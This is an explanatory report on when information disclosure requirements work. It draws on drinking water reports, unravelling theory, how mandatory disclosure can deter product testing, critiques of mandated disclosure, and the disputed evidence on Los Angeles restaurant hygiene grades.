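# When do information disclosure requirements achieve their governance aims?

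## What disclosure requirements are and how they are supposed to work

A disclosure requirement is a legal duty to reveal specified information, either to the public or to a government body. Governments place such duties on manufacturers, banks, hospitals, schools and many others, usually expecting publication to improve conduct and give people grounds for trust. Publication sometimes has these effects, and this report examines the conditions under which it does and why it otherwise fails.

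One disclosure requirement in the United States covers tap water. In 1993 a microbe called cryptosporidium contaminated the water supply of Milwaukee, Wisconsin, and made about 400,000 people ill. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring every community water system to produce a yearly report for its customers on the source of the water, the contaminants in it and any breach of federal limits. Larger systems must do more to distribute the report, as Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) explain in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* A system with up to 500 customers need only supply it on request, while one with 501 to 9,999 must publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Systems with 10,000 or more must mail it, and those with 100,000 or more must also post it online. According to the Transparency Policy Project, in *Disclosing Contaminants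 to Improve Drinking Water Safety*, Congress wanted the reports to help customers make better choices about tap water and to make utilities more vigilant.

### What sets these rules apart

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already set maximum levels for contaminants under a 1974 law. Those limits are conduct standards, so a supplier that exceeds one has broken the law whether or not anybody hears of it. The annual report adds no limit, so a supplier that exceeds one but reports it honestly has still met its reporting duty. A licensing requirement applies earlier than a conduct standard or a reporting duty, because the operator may not start until an official agrees. With a voluntary report, the supplier chooses whether to publish and what to leave out.

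Disclosure requirements may oblige organizations to inform the public or only a regulator, and the two work differently. A confidential report can guide an inspector or a legislator, but it can't influence customers, because they never see it. Early American factory laws, for example, made employers record injury rates for officials. Federal regulators didn't make employers tell workers about hazardous chemicals on the job until 1983.

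In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil coined the term "targeted transparency" for rules that require companies or other organisations to publish standardised, comparable information about specific products or practices for a defined public purpose. The definition excludes warnings such as "keep out of the reach of children", which give an instruction without the facts behind it. It also excludes general right-to-know laws such as the US Freedom of Information Act, which open government files without targeting any particular risk.

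The United States has required food labels since 1906, but financial reporting became the most developed form of mandatory disclosure. After the stock market crash of 1929, the securities acts of 1933 and 1934 required publicly traded companies to disclose their assets and liabilities at regular intervals in a standard format. In 1986, two years after a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress passed a community right-to-know law that created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of factories' toxic emissions. Nutrition labels followed in 1990, and school report cards and star ratings for cars' rollover risk around 2001. Fung and colleagues counted 133 federal disclosure rules between 1996 and 2005, almost a quarter of them about finance. More recently, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have required developers of the most capable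 AI models to disclose information.

Disclosure rules appeal to legislators partly because they can often pass one when they can't pass a limit. After a scandal over Ford Explorers that overturned when their Firestone tyres failed, Congress could not agree on a minimum safety standard, so it legislated rollover star ratings instead. Political feasibility is a poor guide to whether disclosure suits the problem, however. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, advise governments to use other tools when nobody agrees on how to measure the risk, when governments cannot explain it clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee the scheme. For mercury in food they think a ban more appropriate, since buyers would respond to a label in different ways and some would keep eating the contaminated food.

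### Four aims that can come apart

Legislators tend to want a single disclosure rule to help people who use the information make better choices, improve the conduct of the organisations that disclose it, increase public trust, and give government evidence it can act on. The water reports are a good reason to consider these aims separately.

Disclosure seems to have improved the conduct of water systems. Baker and colleagues estimate that it cut violations of health-based standards by about 33 percent, and that the drop lasted at least four years. It seems to have done little for household choice. Water systems are local monopolies, so a dissatisfied household can buy bottled water or a filter but can't switch suppliers, and the Transparency Policy Project found the reports too inconsistent in units and format for residents to compare systems. The effect on trust is unclear. In a 2021 Gallup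 poll, 80 percent of respondents still worried a great deal or a fair amount about pollution of drinking water, but nobody knows what the figure would have been without the reports. The government's own evidence also remained patchy. Federal auditors estimated in 2011 that about a quarter of health-based violations, and more than four-fifths of monitoring violations, were missing from the EPA's national data or recorded incorrectly.

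Accurate bad news can embarrass a supplier into making repairs and frighten its customers at the same time. Disclosures can also be more reassuring than the facts justify. Officials in Washington, D.C., knew for years about lead in the city's water while its contaminant reports carried the words "Your Drinking Water Is Safe". Any trust that readers drew from that line was misplaced, and a survey would have been wrong to count it as a success.

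Organizations can improve their conduct even when the intended readers make little use of the disclosed information. In the studies that Fung and colleagues reviewed, workers understood only about 60 percent of the information on safety sheets for workplace chemicals, and seldom changed their habits because of it. Yet in one early survey, 30 percent of employers had switched to safer substances.

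### The action cycle

The standard account of how publication is supposed to change conduct is the action cycle. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, break it into six parts:

1. Government adopts the rule.
2. Organisations publish information they would otherwise have kept back.
3. Users notice it, understand it and weigh it.
4. Users act differently.
5. The disclosing organisations perceive the change and work out what it means for them.
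6. They respond.

The rollover stars are meant to lead buyers to pick steadier cars, so that manufacturers see sales of their top-heavy models fall and respond with new designs.

Disclosure can fail at any step. The information may leave out what matters. For example, water that passes its test at the filtration plant can pick up lead from old pipes on the way to the tap. Users may misread the information, as dieters did when they bought low-fat food without looking at the calories. Or they may understand it but have no alternative, like a worker who learns that a solvent is dangerous but has no other job prospects. At later steps, a hospital that loses patients may not know whether they left because of its safety record or their insurance. A carmaker may interpret buyers' responses correctly and still need three or four years to redesign the car.

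The last link also requires that the response be useful. The 2004 paper distinguishes a policy's *effects*, meaning any observable change in behaviour, from its *effectiveness*, meaning change that significantly advances the policy's purpose. Congress introduced nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer. If shoppers use them to find biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have had an effect but have not been effective.

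In this account, disclosure works when the information becomes "embedded" in decisions people already make. Users must find it worth having, receive it in a usable form at the time and place of the decision, and be able to understand it. A restaurant's hygiene grade posted at its door does well on all of these. The same tests apply to the disclosers, whose managers must see how users react, understand the reaction and have some reason to care. Managers needn't share the public's goals, so long as pursuing profit or reputation leads them to serve those goals.

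Users often depend on intermediaries, such as journalists, campaign groups or analysts, to turn raw data into something they can act on. In mortgage lending, for example, American banks have had to disclose where they lend since 1975, and later also to whom. Community groups study this data, though few borrowers do. Regulators consider a bank's record of serving its local communities when it asks to merge with another bank, so complaints from these groups can put a merger at risk.

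Fung and colleagues examined eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen American and three international, and concluded that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive. They graded only the eight that had been studied most.

| Policy | Grade given by Fung and colleagues | What they thought decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate financial reporting | Highly effective | Investors use the figures routinely, and managers watch investors |
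| Los Angeles restaurant grades | Highly effective | Diners see the grade as they choose |
| Mortgage lending disclosure | Highly effective | Community groups and regulators use the data, especially at mergers |
| Nutrition labels | Moderately effective | Some shoppers respond; many buy on price and taste |
| Toxic release reporting | Moderately effective | Regulators and some firms reacted; most residents did not |
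| Workplace chemical hazards | Moderately effective | Employers used the sheets more than workers did |
| Cardiac surgery reports, New York and Pennsylvania | Ineffective, though New York's perhaps moderately effective | Few patients used the ratings |
| Notice of plant closures | Ineffective | Sixty days' notice comes after the decision |

Neither "six out of eight" nor "frequently ineffective" tells us how often disclosure policies succeed in general. The researchers chose mature, well-studied policies and acknowledge that these were not a random sample. They also built their theory from the same cases it explains, so the fit between embeddedness and success is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears.

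The water reports fit least well. Violations fell by a third on the later national estimate, although *Full Disclosure* treats the reports as a failure because customers got technical, out-of-date documents they could hardly use. Baker and colleagues doubt that customers caused much of the drop. Drinking accounts for perhaps 3 percent of household water use, so a supplier loses almost nothing when people switch to bottled water. The researchers also think political pressure is an unlikely cause, because the response did not vary with the income, race or party of the people served. Their best guess is that suppliers learned something about their own operations by measuring and reporting, but the study had no data on what went on inside each system.

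Organizations can also change their conduct because they anticipate a public reaction. Weil and colleagues note that some chemical companies and water agencies acted before the public had reacted. The action cycle therefore describes one route from publication to better conduct, in which users respond to the information, and a rule can do some good even if that route fails.

### How to tell whether a rule worked

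If conduct improves after a disclosure rule takes effect, that is weak evidence that the rule worked, because nobody can observe the same firms in the same years without it. This problem weakens much of the early evidence. In 2001 thirty car models earned only one or two rollover stars, and by 2005 only one model scored that low. But the scandal had frightened buyers before the ratings existed, stability-control technology was spreading, and regulators had changed the test in 2004. Home loans to black borrowers also rose by 94 percent between 1993 and 2000, but the economy was growing and government-backed lending was expanding in those years. One study that Fung and colleagues cite attributed most of the growth in minority lending to banks not covered by the community-lending law that was supposed to pressure banks to lend.

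Difference-in-differences is the usual repair. It compares the change in a group subject to a rule with the change in a similar group that is not. Take an invented example, in which a state makes its large water suppliers publish reports and exempts its small ones. Before the rule the large suppliers commit 10 violations a year per hundred suppliers, and the small ones 8. Afterwards the figures are 6 and 7. A simple before-and-after comparison credits the rule with a fall of 4. The small suppliers, though, improved by 1 with no rule at all, so the estimate is:

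(6 − 10) − (7 − 8) = −3

Without the rule the large suppliers would presumably have drifted down to 9. They reached 6, a cut of one third.

The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule, which no data can confirm directly. A placebo test probes this assumption by repeating the calculation where the true effect must be zero. For instance, researchers can pretend that the rule began three years early and use only data from before its real start. If the large suppliers had already fallen from 13 to 10 over those years while the small ones stayed at 8, the test would produce an "effect" of −3, as large as the original estimate, which would then lose its credibility. Researchers can also run the test on an outcome the rule should not affect. Neither version would detect a second shock that affects only the large suppliers in the year the rule takes effect.

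Baker and colleagues applied difference-in-differences to violations from 1990 to 2001, matching systems on their characteristics and earlier records and comparing those on either side of the size thresholds. They found little robust difference between the effects of publishing, mailing and posting online, and disclosure itself seemed to matter more than the method. However, every community system had to prepare a report from the same first year, so no group was exempt. The design is therefore better suited to comparing delivery methods than to comparing disclosure with no disclosure, and the 33 percent figure probably depends more on timing than the invented example does.

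Misreporting is a harder problem, because suppliers take the water samples themselves and states report the violations to the federal government. Under-reporting at a steady rate mainly makes the estimate less precise. But if the disclosure rule changes how people measure or report, the estimate is biased, because hidden violations look the same as prevented ones in the data. Earlier research had found suppliers sampling strategically to avoid detecting violations. The authors did not check for this nationally, which would have required going through paper records for more than 46,000 systems. They did check whether suppliers were adding more disinfectant, which kills microbes but leaves by-products that may cause cancer, and found no evidence that they were.

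Success is most safely measured with data that the disclosing organizations don't produce themselves. For example, economists who studied the Los Angeles restaurant grades looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, which restaurants don't report.

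## Why firms stay silent, and what compulsion adds

A firm with good results usually wants to publicize them. In 1981 two economists argued that, under the right conditions, this incentive is enough to make firms with bad results disclose them too, even when no rule requires it. Economists call this process unravelling. It is rarely complete in real markets, and the reasons it stops are the best guide to what a legal duty to disclose can add.

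### Unravelling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may leave the label blank or write something vague like "at least three apples", but may not lie. Grossman assumed a law against lying and asked what a duty to disclose would add.

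Suppose many sellers have boxes ranging evenly from 0 to 100 apples, and an apple is worth $1. If every seller leaves the label blank, buyers pay $50 for a box, the value of the average one. A seller with 80 apples loses $30 by staying silent and so labels the box, as does everyone else with more than 50. The remaining blank boxes hold 25 apples on average, so buyers pay only $25 for one. Sellers with more than 25 apples then label theirs, the price of a blank box falls to $12.50, and so on, until only sellers with empty boxes have nothing to gain from a label. Buyers who can follow this reasoning will assume from the start that a blank box is empty. They will also take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven.

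Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal any fact about his product but can't misreport one. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. The result doesn't depend on competition, because Grossman's seller is a monopolist. Buyers don't need past experience of the seller either, since they can work out why someone would leave a label blank.

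If markets generally worked like this, a disclosure requirement would add little. Grossman concluded that disclosure being cheap and useful is not enough to justify a requirement, because sellers would then disclose anyway. He thought a requirement could even do harm. American securities law obliges a company issuing new stock to disclose every material fact, so buyers who lose money can sue over an omission. Companies protect themselves by disclosing so much that buyers struggle to find what matters. But Grossman urged "extreme caution" about his policy conclusion, because the result fails when disclosure is costly.

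Firms disclose much less than the theory predicts. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) reviewed research focusing on health care, education and finance and concluded that unravelling often doesn't happen. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that when Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants decide whether to publish their hygiene grades, only 58 percent of inspections led to a published grade. The best A-grade restaurants were less likely to publish than the weaker ones, perhaps because they felt no need to prove themselves. A diner who always assumed the worst of a silent restaurant would therefore sometimes have been wrong.

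### Four reasons why it stops

The simplest reason is cost. Suppose buyers only trust a label if an inspector has certified it, and the inspector charges the seller an amount c. A seller with q apples then gets q − c by disclosing. If everyone with fewer than q apples stays silent, a blank box is worth q/2 on average. The marginal seller, who is indifferent between the two, satisfies:

q − c = q/2, so q = 2c

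With a $10 inspection, sellers with fewer than 20 apples stay silent and blank boxes sell for $10. If the inspection costs $50, no seller gains by disclosing. Real disclosure costs can be large. Levin, Peck and Ye note that drug makers spend heavily to certify that a new drug is safe and effective, and attribute much of that spending to disclosing the drug's quality rather than learning it.

A disclosure requirement would make the silent fifth of apple sellers spend $10 each on disclosure, and it's hard to see who would benefit. Buyers were already paying $10 for boxes that held ten apples on average, so they weren't overpaying as a group. Requiring these sellers to disclose is worthwhile only if somebody would use the information to make a better decision, such as a cook who needs at least 15 apples and would avoid a box with five. A requirement can also lower the cost of disclosure. Grossman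 gives the example of a house, which could have so many defects that a buyer doesn't know what to ask about. Having the seller certify that every part of the house works would be very expensive, but a duty to report only known defects is much cheaper.

A second obstacle is that buyers may not know whether the seller has any information to disclose. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, analysed this problem in 1985. Suppose that some sellers have never counted their apples and can't prove it. Their boxes hold 50 apples on average, which raises the average value of a blank box and gives cover to sellers who have counted and didn't like the answer. If u is the share of sellers who haven't counted, sellers who have counted stay silent whenever they have fewer than v apples, where v is also the average content of a blank box:

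v = [50u + (1 − u)(v/100)(v/2)] / [u + (1 − u)(v/100)]

The solution is v = 100√u / (1 + √u). A little doubt about what sellers know lets quite a lot of them stay silent. If one seller in five hasn't counted, sellers who know their box holds fewer than about 31 apples can hide. Even if only one in a hundred hasn't counted, those with fewer than nine can hide.

Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) applies the same reasoning to safety. Firms that know their product is dangerous can "ride on the coattails" of firms that never investigated. Milgrom had acknowledged that his result excluded this problem by assuming that the buyer could in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

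Compulsion helps more here than it did when cost kept firms silent, provided the state can find out what firms know. Polinsky and Shavell think it can often do this better than a private auditor, because it can subpoena records and make people testify under oath. If the duty is well enforced, the only blank boxes left are those that nobody has counted. Buyers will then pay $50 for a blank box instead of $31, so sellers who really don't know the count also gain.

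A duty to reveal bad news also changes what people infer from silence. If shareholders can sue a company for concealing bad news, they have less reason to fear the worst when the company says nothing, so it gains less from announcing good news. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) present a model in which the risk of such lawsuits crowds out favourable announcements. They still conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors.

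Unravelling also needs readers who treat silence as bad news, and many people don't. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this in a laboratory with 324 people, most of them undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a computer gave one player, the sender, a whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing, and another player, the receiver, then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, while receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. In theory, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 when the sender says nothing.

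Senders reported about 95 percent of 4s and 5s and more than 80 percent of 3s, but only 44.5 percent of 2s. In the groups that got no feedback, receivers guessed about 2.25 on average when a sender stayed silent, so a sender with a 2 typically earned more by hiding it. Receivers underestimated how often other people reported 2s and 3s, so they overestimated silent senders' numbers.

Receivers did no better when the stakes were ten times higher, when players swapped roles and had the chance to hide numbers themselves, or when they saw statistics on how often senders had reported each number. They improved only when they learned the true number after every round, and by the last 15 rounds those players had almost stopped guessing too high. Few markets provide that kind of feedback. Jin and colleagues note that people who buy a cereal soon find out whether it is crunchy, but may never find out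 how much fat is in their salad dressing. The size of the error among students playing for about $27 each can't be carried over to shoppers or investors. But the experiment does rule out cost and doubt as explanations, since reporting was free and every receiver knew that the sender had a number.

A disclosure requirement gives readers the figure itself, so they no longer have to draw the right conclusion from silence. If the requirement also specifies which items appear on the label, firms can't choose which figures to show. That choice matters in a variant of Milgrom's model, where the buyer can absorb only some of the facts about a product and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A buyer who understands this will assume that the missing facts are no better than the worst one reported, but a less sceptical buyer will be misled.

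The last obstacle arises when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Unravelling works because buyers pay less for a product of unknown quality. Suppose apple growers spray a pesticide that drifts onto neighbouring homes but leaves no trace on the fruit. Buyers who care only about the fruit will pay the same whatever a grower discloses about spraying. Even the most careful grower gains nothing by disclosing, so any cost of disclosing will keep them all silent. Better reasoning by buyers wouldn't help, because the spraying doesn't affect the fruit they buy.

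Factory pollution works much like this, and a disclosure requirement may be the only way for neighbours to learn about it. But disclosure does less to remedy the problem here than in the other cases. Buyers who learn that a box is nearly empty punish the seller by paying less, whereas neighbours who learn of pesticide drift have no purchase to withdraw, so any pressure has to come from regulators, courts, campaigners or customers who care about other people. Grossman, Milgrom, and Polinsky and Shavell model only sellers and buyers, so their results are little help in predicting whether this pressure will appear.

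### When a duty to publish discourages testing

In the apple examples, sellers either had the information or lacked it by chance. Real firms decide what to investigate, and a firm that must publish whatever it finds may prefer not to look.

Suppose a firm sells a new heater that is worth $100 to a buyer if it is safe and nothing if it isn't. The probability that it is safe is 0.8, and the firm can find out for certain with a $5 test. Until it runs the test, the firm knows no more than buyers do. Buyers pay exactly what they expect the heater to be worth, and won't take one they know is unsafe.

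Suppose first that the law obliges the firm to publish any result it has, and that the firm obeys. If it tests, it can expect:

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 5 = 75

If the firm doesn't test, buyers see no result, correctly conclude that there was no test, and pay 0.8 × $100 = $80. Testing would add an expense without raising the firm's average revenue, which is $80 either way, so the firm doesn't test.

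Now suppose that disclosure is voluntary and that buyers can't see whether the firm has tested. If they assume that it hasn't, they will pay $80 for a heater with no published result. The firm can take advantage of this by testing, publishing the result if the heater passes and keeping quiet if it fails:

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 − 5 = 91

This is more than $80, so the firm tests. Buyers should eventually work this out and stop paying $80 to firms that publish nothing. If they expect a test, they will take silence to mean failure and pay nothing. Testing would then bring in $75 and silence nothing, so the firm would still test. More generally, if a heater without a result sells for s dollars, testing is more profitable than silence whenever 75 + 0.2s is greater than s, which holds for any s below 93.75. Buyers never have reason to pay more than $80 for such a heater, so the firm always tests.

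The firm would earn $80 instead of $75 if buyers knew it hadn't tested, but it can't prove that it isn't hiding a result. If firms have a duty to publish and people trust it, silence shows that the firm has no result, so it no longer has a reason to test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, described this outcome as paradoxical: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose".

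If the test cost more than $16, the firm might not test under voluntary disclosure either. Buyers who expected no test would pay $80 if the firm stayed silent, so an 80% chance of raising the price to $100 would be worth only 0.8 × $20 = $16 to the firm.

Less testing isn't always a loss. In the example so far, nobody is worse off without the test, because the buyer of an unsafe heater loses only money, and the lower price already allows for that risk. But suppose an unsafe heater also causes fires that cost the neighbours $100 on average, and a failed test would keep it off the market. Testing would then save the neighbours an expected $20 at a cost of $5, but the firm would still skip the test because it would have to publish the result.

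Polinsky and Shavell model a more realistic market, in which testing costs some firms more than others and buyers don't know which firms have tested. Some firms test even when they must publish their results, because knowing the risk lets them set a more profitable price. But more firms test when disclosure is voluntary, because they can hide a bad result and because buyers would otherwise suspect them of hiding one, to their detriment, even if they hadn't tested.

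Which system is better for society depends on the market. Under a duty to publish, buyers see every test result and judge untested products fairly. Under voluntary disclosure, firms test more and buyers see more good results, but the bad ones stay hidden. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either system can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition for telling which. They do expect firms to test too little under a duty to publish, because much of the benefit of the information goes to buyers. When demand is linear, the information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. These results are theoretical. They show that a duty to publish can deter testing, but they don't measure how much testing any actual law has deterred.

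The deterrent also depends on enforcement. Suppose the heater firm could test, conceal a failure and face an expected penalty F, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. As long as buyers pay $80 when the firm discloses nothing, this plan brings in 91 − 0.2F dollars, which is more than the $80 from not testing if F is below $55. Weak enforcement therefore gives the firm a reason to test and hide its failures. Strong enforcement removes that reason but gives the firm one not to test, so stricter penalties alone won't get the bad result to the public.

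Requiring the firm to test as well as publish solves the problem in the example. The firm must spend the $5 and can expect $75, and it can no longer sell an untested heater for $80. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if government could perfectly control what firms find out, it should require them to disclose it. But this works only if officials know which test matters and can check that the firm ran it properly. The requirement is also wasteful unless the result is worth more than the test costs.

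Existing testing rules show how hard the first condition is to meet. According to Polinsky and Shavell, American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and needn't test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a particular flame for 30 minutes, but needn't find out whether the smoke is poisonous. A manufacturer that suspects a problem outside the required test has the same reason as before not to investigate, and so does an AI developer deciding whether to look for a dangerous ability that no rule mentions. Under the drinking water rules, which combine the two duties, a supplier that skips required sampling commits a violation even if its water is clean. Suppliers have still avoided bad results by choosing their samples strategically.

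Liability for harm can reduce the problem without a prescribed test. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation don't mind the risk, so a bad test result no longer reduces sales. The firm still wants to know the risk because it affects the firm's costs. Polinsky and Shavell find that voluntary and mandatory disclosure are then equivalent. If buyers can protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug only with meals, the firm may want to publish bad news so that they take the right precautions. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken proper care pays nothing, so buyers bear the loss and the firm again has reason to avoid testing. Strict liability has this advantage only if victims can trace the harm to the firm and the firm can afford to pay, which is least likely when the harm is very large.

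## Whether the public reads and uses what is disclosed

The action cycle needs people to notice published information, understand it and act on it. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think few people do. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred duties to disclose. They then surveyed research on whether such duties help people make better decisions, and concluded that the duties generally don't.

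### The case against mandated disclosure

A software site put a clause in its licence agreement promising $1,000 to a user who responded, and nobody did until four months and 3,000 downloads later. In a more systematic study, about one person in 1,000 scrolled through the terms of an online contract. The median reader spent 29 seconds, long enough to read fewer than 150 words, on terms that averaged more than 2,000.

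Even people who receive an explanation often fail to take it in. Patients tested right after a doctor explains a treatment commonly answer only a third to a half of simple questions correctly. In one study, researchers wrote to patients about the conflicts of interest in how health plans pay doctors, then phoned them to test and repeat the main points. Most patients still couldn't answer more than half of the questions.

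Some people don't want the information or have no use for it. Many patients, especially the old or very ill, would rather leave medical decisions to somebody else, and many have made up their minds before they hear the formal list of risks. Some states passed laws to make sure women with breast cancer heard about breast-sparing surgery. Use of that surgery rose by 6 to 13 percent, but the increase lasted only 3 to 12 months.

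Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure works only if legislators, firms and users all do what is required of them, and that they rarely do. If each of the six parts of the action cycle succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, the whole cycle would succeed about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). In practice the parts aren't independent, because a clearer label can help people notice, understand and use the information.

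Even a good document has to compete with all the others for readers' attention. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014), the book that grew out of the article, describes an imaginary day in the life of someone who reads every disclosure. As the law professor Ryan Bubb recounts in his review, *TMI?*, the day starts with the small print in a television advertisement and a slow, studious breakfast. The book also makes a stronger claim than the article, stating that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

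That claim goes further than the evidence. Most of the research in the 2010 article deals with loans, medical consent and contracts, where people face long texts about decisions they seldom make. It has much less to do with short ratings that people see every week. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also judge disclosure by whether readers decide better, so they largely leave open whether firms behave better. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* similarly objects that they ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work.

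### Simple formats and a few attentive buyers

Defenders of disclosure have two main replies. The first is that disclosures can be shortened and delivered when people are choosing, which is the idea behind targeted transparency. The second is that most people don't need to read them. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that a minority of careful buyers can discipline a seller who offers everyone the same product.

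Suppose a restaurant serves 1,000 meals a week and makes $4 on each, and that keeping the kitchen clean enough for an A grade costs $200 a week. If a share *a* of its customers would go elsewhere on seeing a B, a B costs the owner:

1,000 × *a* × $4 = $4,000*a* a week

Cleaning pays for itself once more than 5 percent of customers look at the card. The rest then eat in a clean restaurant without having looked at it.

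The same calculation shows why it is hard to improve contract terms through disclosure. If one buyer in 1,000 reads the terms, a harsh clause costs the seller at most a thousandth of its sales, and almost any clause that favours the seller is worth more than that. A simpler format could therefore matter a great deal even if most buyers still ignored it, because it might raise the share who read the terms from one in 1,000 to one in 20. The argument fails if the seller can tell which buyers read the terms and treat those buyers better than the rest.

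### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene grades became the standard example of disclosure done well. Fung and colleagues rated the Los Angeles scheme highly effective, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once called it an "emblem of simplification".

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera film of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection results, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors already scored restaurants out of 100. From then on, restaurants got an A card for their window if they scored 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and a card showing the number for anything lower. Cities in the county could choose whether to make display compulsory. By the end of 1998, 80 percent of the restaurants studied were in cities that had done so.

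Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions before and after the county introduced grade cards. The average score rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 at the end of 1998, but part of the rise came from two changes in how inspectors awarded points. After adjusting for those changes, Jin and Leslie attributed increases of 4.4 points where display was compulsory and 3.25 where it was voluntary to the cards. They relied mostly on before-and-after comparisons because the county gave a card to every restaurant it inspected, leaving no ungraded group.

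Their evidence on diners is better. It uses revenue from sales-tax records and compares graded restaurants with those still waiting for their first graded inspection. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene score. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at A-grade restaurants and 0.7 percent at B-grade ones, and fell by 1 percent at C-grade ones. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year, enough to pay for a lot of cleaning by the standard of the invented restaurant above.

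Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. To tell the two apart, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions and reported that those for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after this result was published, and officials or commentators cited it in 61 percent of the adoption debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019).

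Ho and colleagues had believed the result, but began to doubt it while planning a trial of grading in Seattle. Jin and Leslie had used hospital data for 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the series to 1983 to 2009 and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the state, which far outnumber hospital admissions. The longer record shows one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which peaked in Southern California around 1994. The main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, and cases were already falling when Los Angeles introduced its grade cards.

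They fell just as fast next door. Orange County has not graded restaurants in modern times, yet its rate of reported salmonella, per 100,000 people, followed almost the same path:

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles began grading | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

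Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied Jin and Leslie's model to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, though none had. The estimated effect was a fall in admissions of roughly a quarter, about the same as the estimate for Los Angeles with the same data.

The model had another fault, which made the outbreak's influence worse. Jin and Leslie used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, so that anything affecting all stomach complaints in Los Angeles would cancel out. But outside Los Angeles their model gave foodborne and other digestive admissions one shared trend, although the former were falling and the latter rising. The difference this makes is easiest to see with the rest of Southern California as the comparison group. The figures below are rounded changes in the logarithm of admissions, on which −0.19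 is a fall of about 17 percent. With a separate trend for each type of illness:

- Foodborne illness, Los Angeles minus the other southern counties: −0.19 − (−0.19) = 0.00
- Other digestive illness: 0.08 − 0.09 = −0.01
- Effect of grading: 0.00 − (−0.01) = 0.01

With a single shared trend of −0.05 for the other counties:

- Foodborne illness: −0.20 − (−0.05) = −0.15
- Other digestive illness: 0.09 − (−0.05) = 0.14
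- Effect of grading: −0.15 − 0.14 = −0.29

With the shared trend, the estimated effect goes from almost nothing to a fall of about a quarter. When the comparison is with the whole of California, a smaller fall remains in the 1995 to 1999 data after the correction alone. That fall shrinks further and is no longer statistically significant when Ho and colleagues add campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning that the original study left out.

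Jin and Leslie's *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply* (2019) defended the original conclusion. They pointed out that admissions in Los Angeles did fall relative to central and northern California, and that if the rest of southern California also improved, the Los Angeles rule may have had spillovers there. For example, restaurants in Orange County might have cleaned up to compete with graded ones across the county line.

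The timing and location of the decline count against the spillover theory. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, note that the decline began in 1994, more than three years before the first grade card. The supposed effect also appeared at full size across ten counties in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors had visited most of the roughly 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles. Spillovers would also undermine the original study, which treated neighbouring areas as unaffected. Jin and Leslie have since accepted that estimates with separate trends are more trustworthy. The egg outbreak is a much better explanation for the decline, which leaves no good evidence that the Los Angeles grades prevented illness.

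Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, and say they have no evidence against those findings. The revenue result doesn't depend on the hospital data. The scores are now weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens, because the fall in admissions was the main reason to believe that they reflected better hygiene. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent when the scheme began to 83 percent by 2003, but either better hygiene or easier marking could explain that increase.

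### When the grade means little

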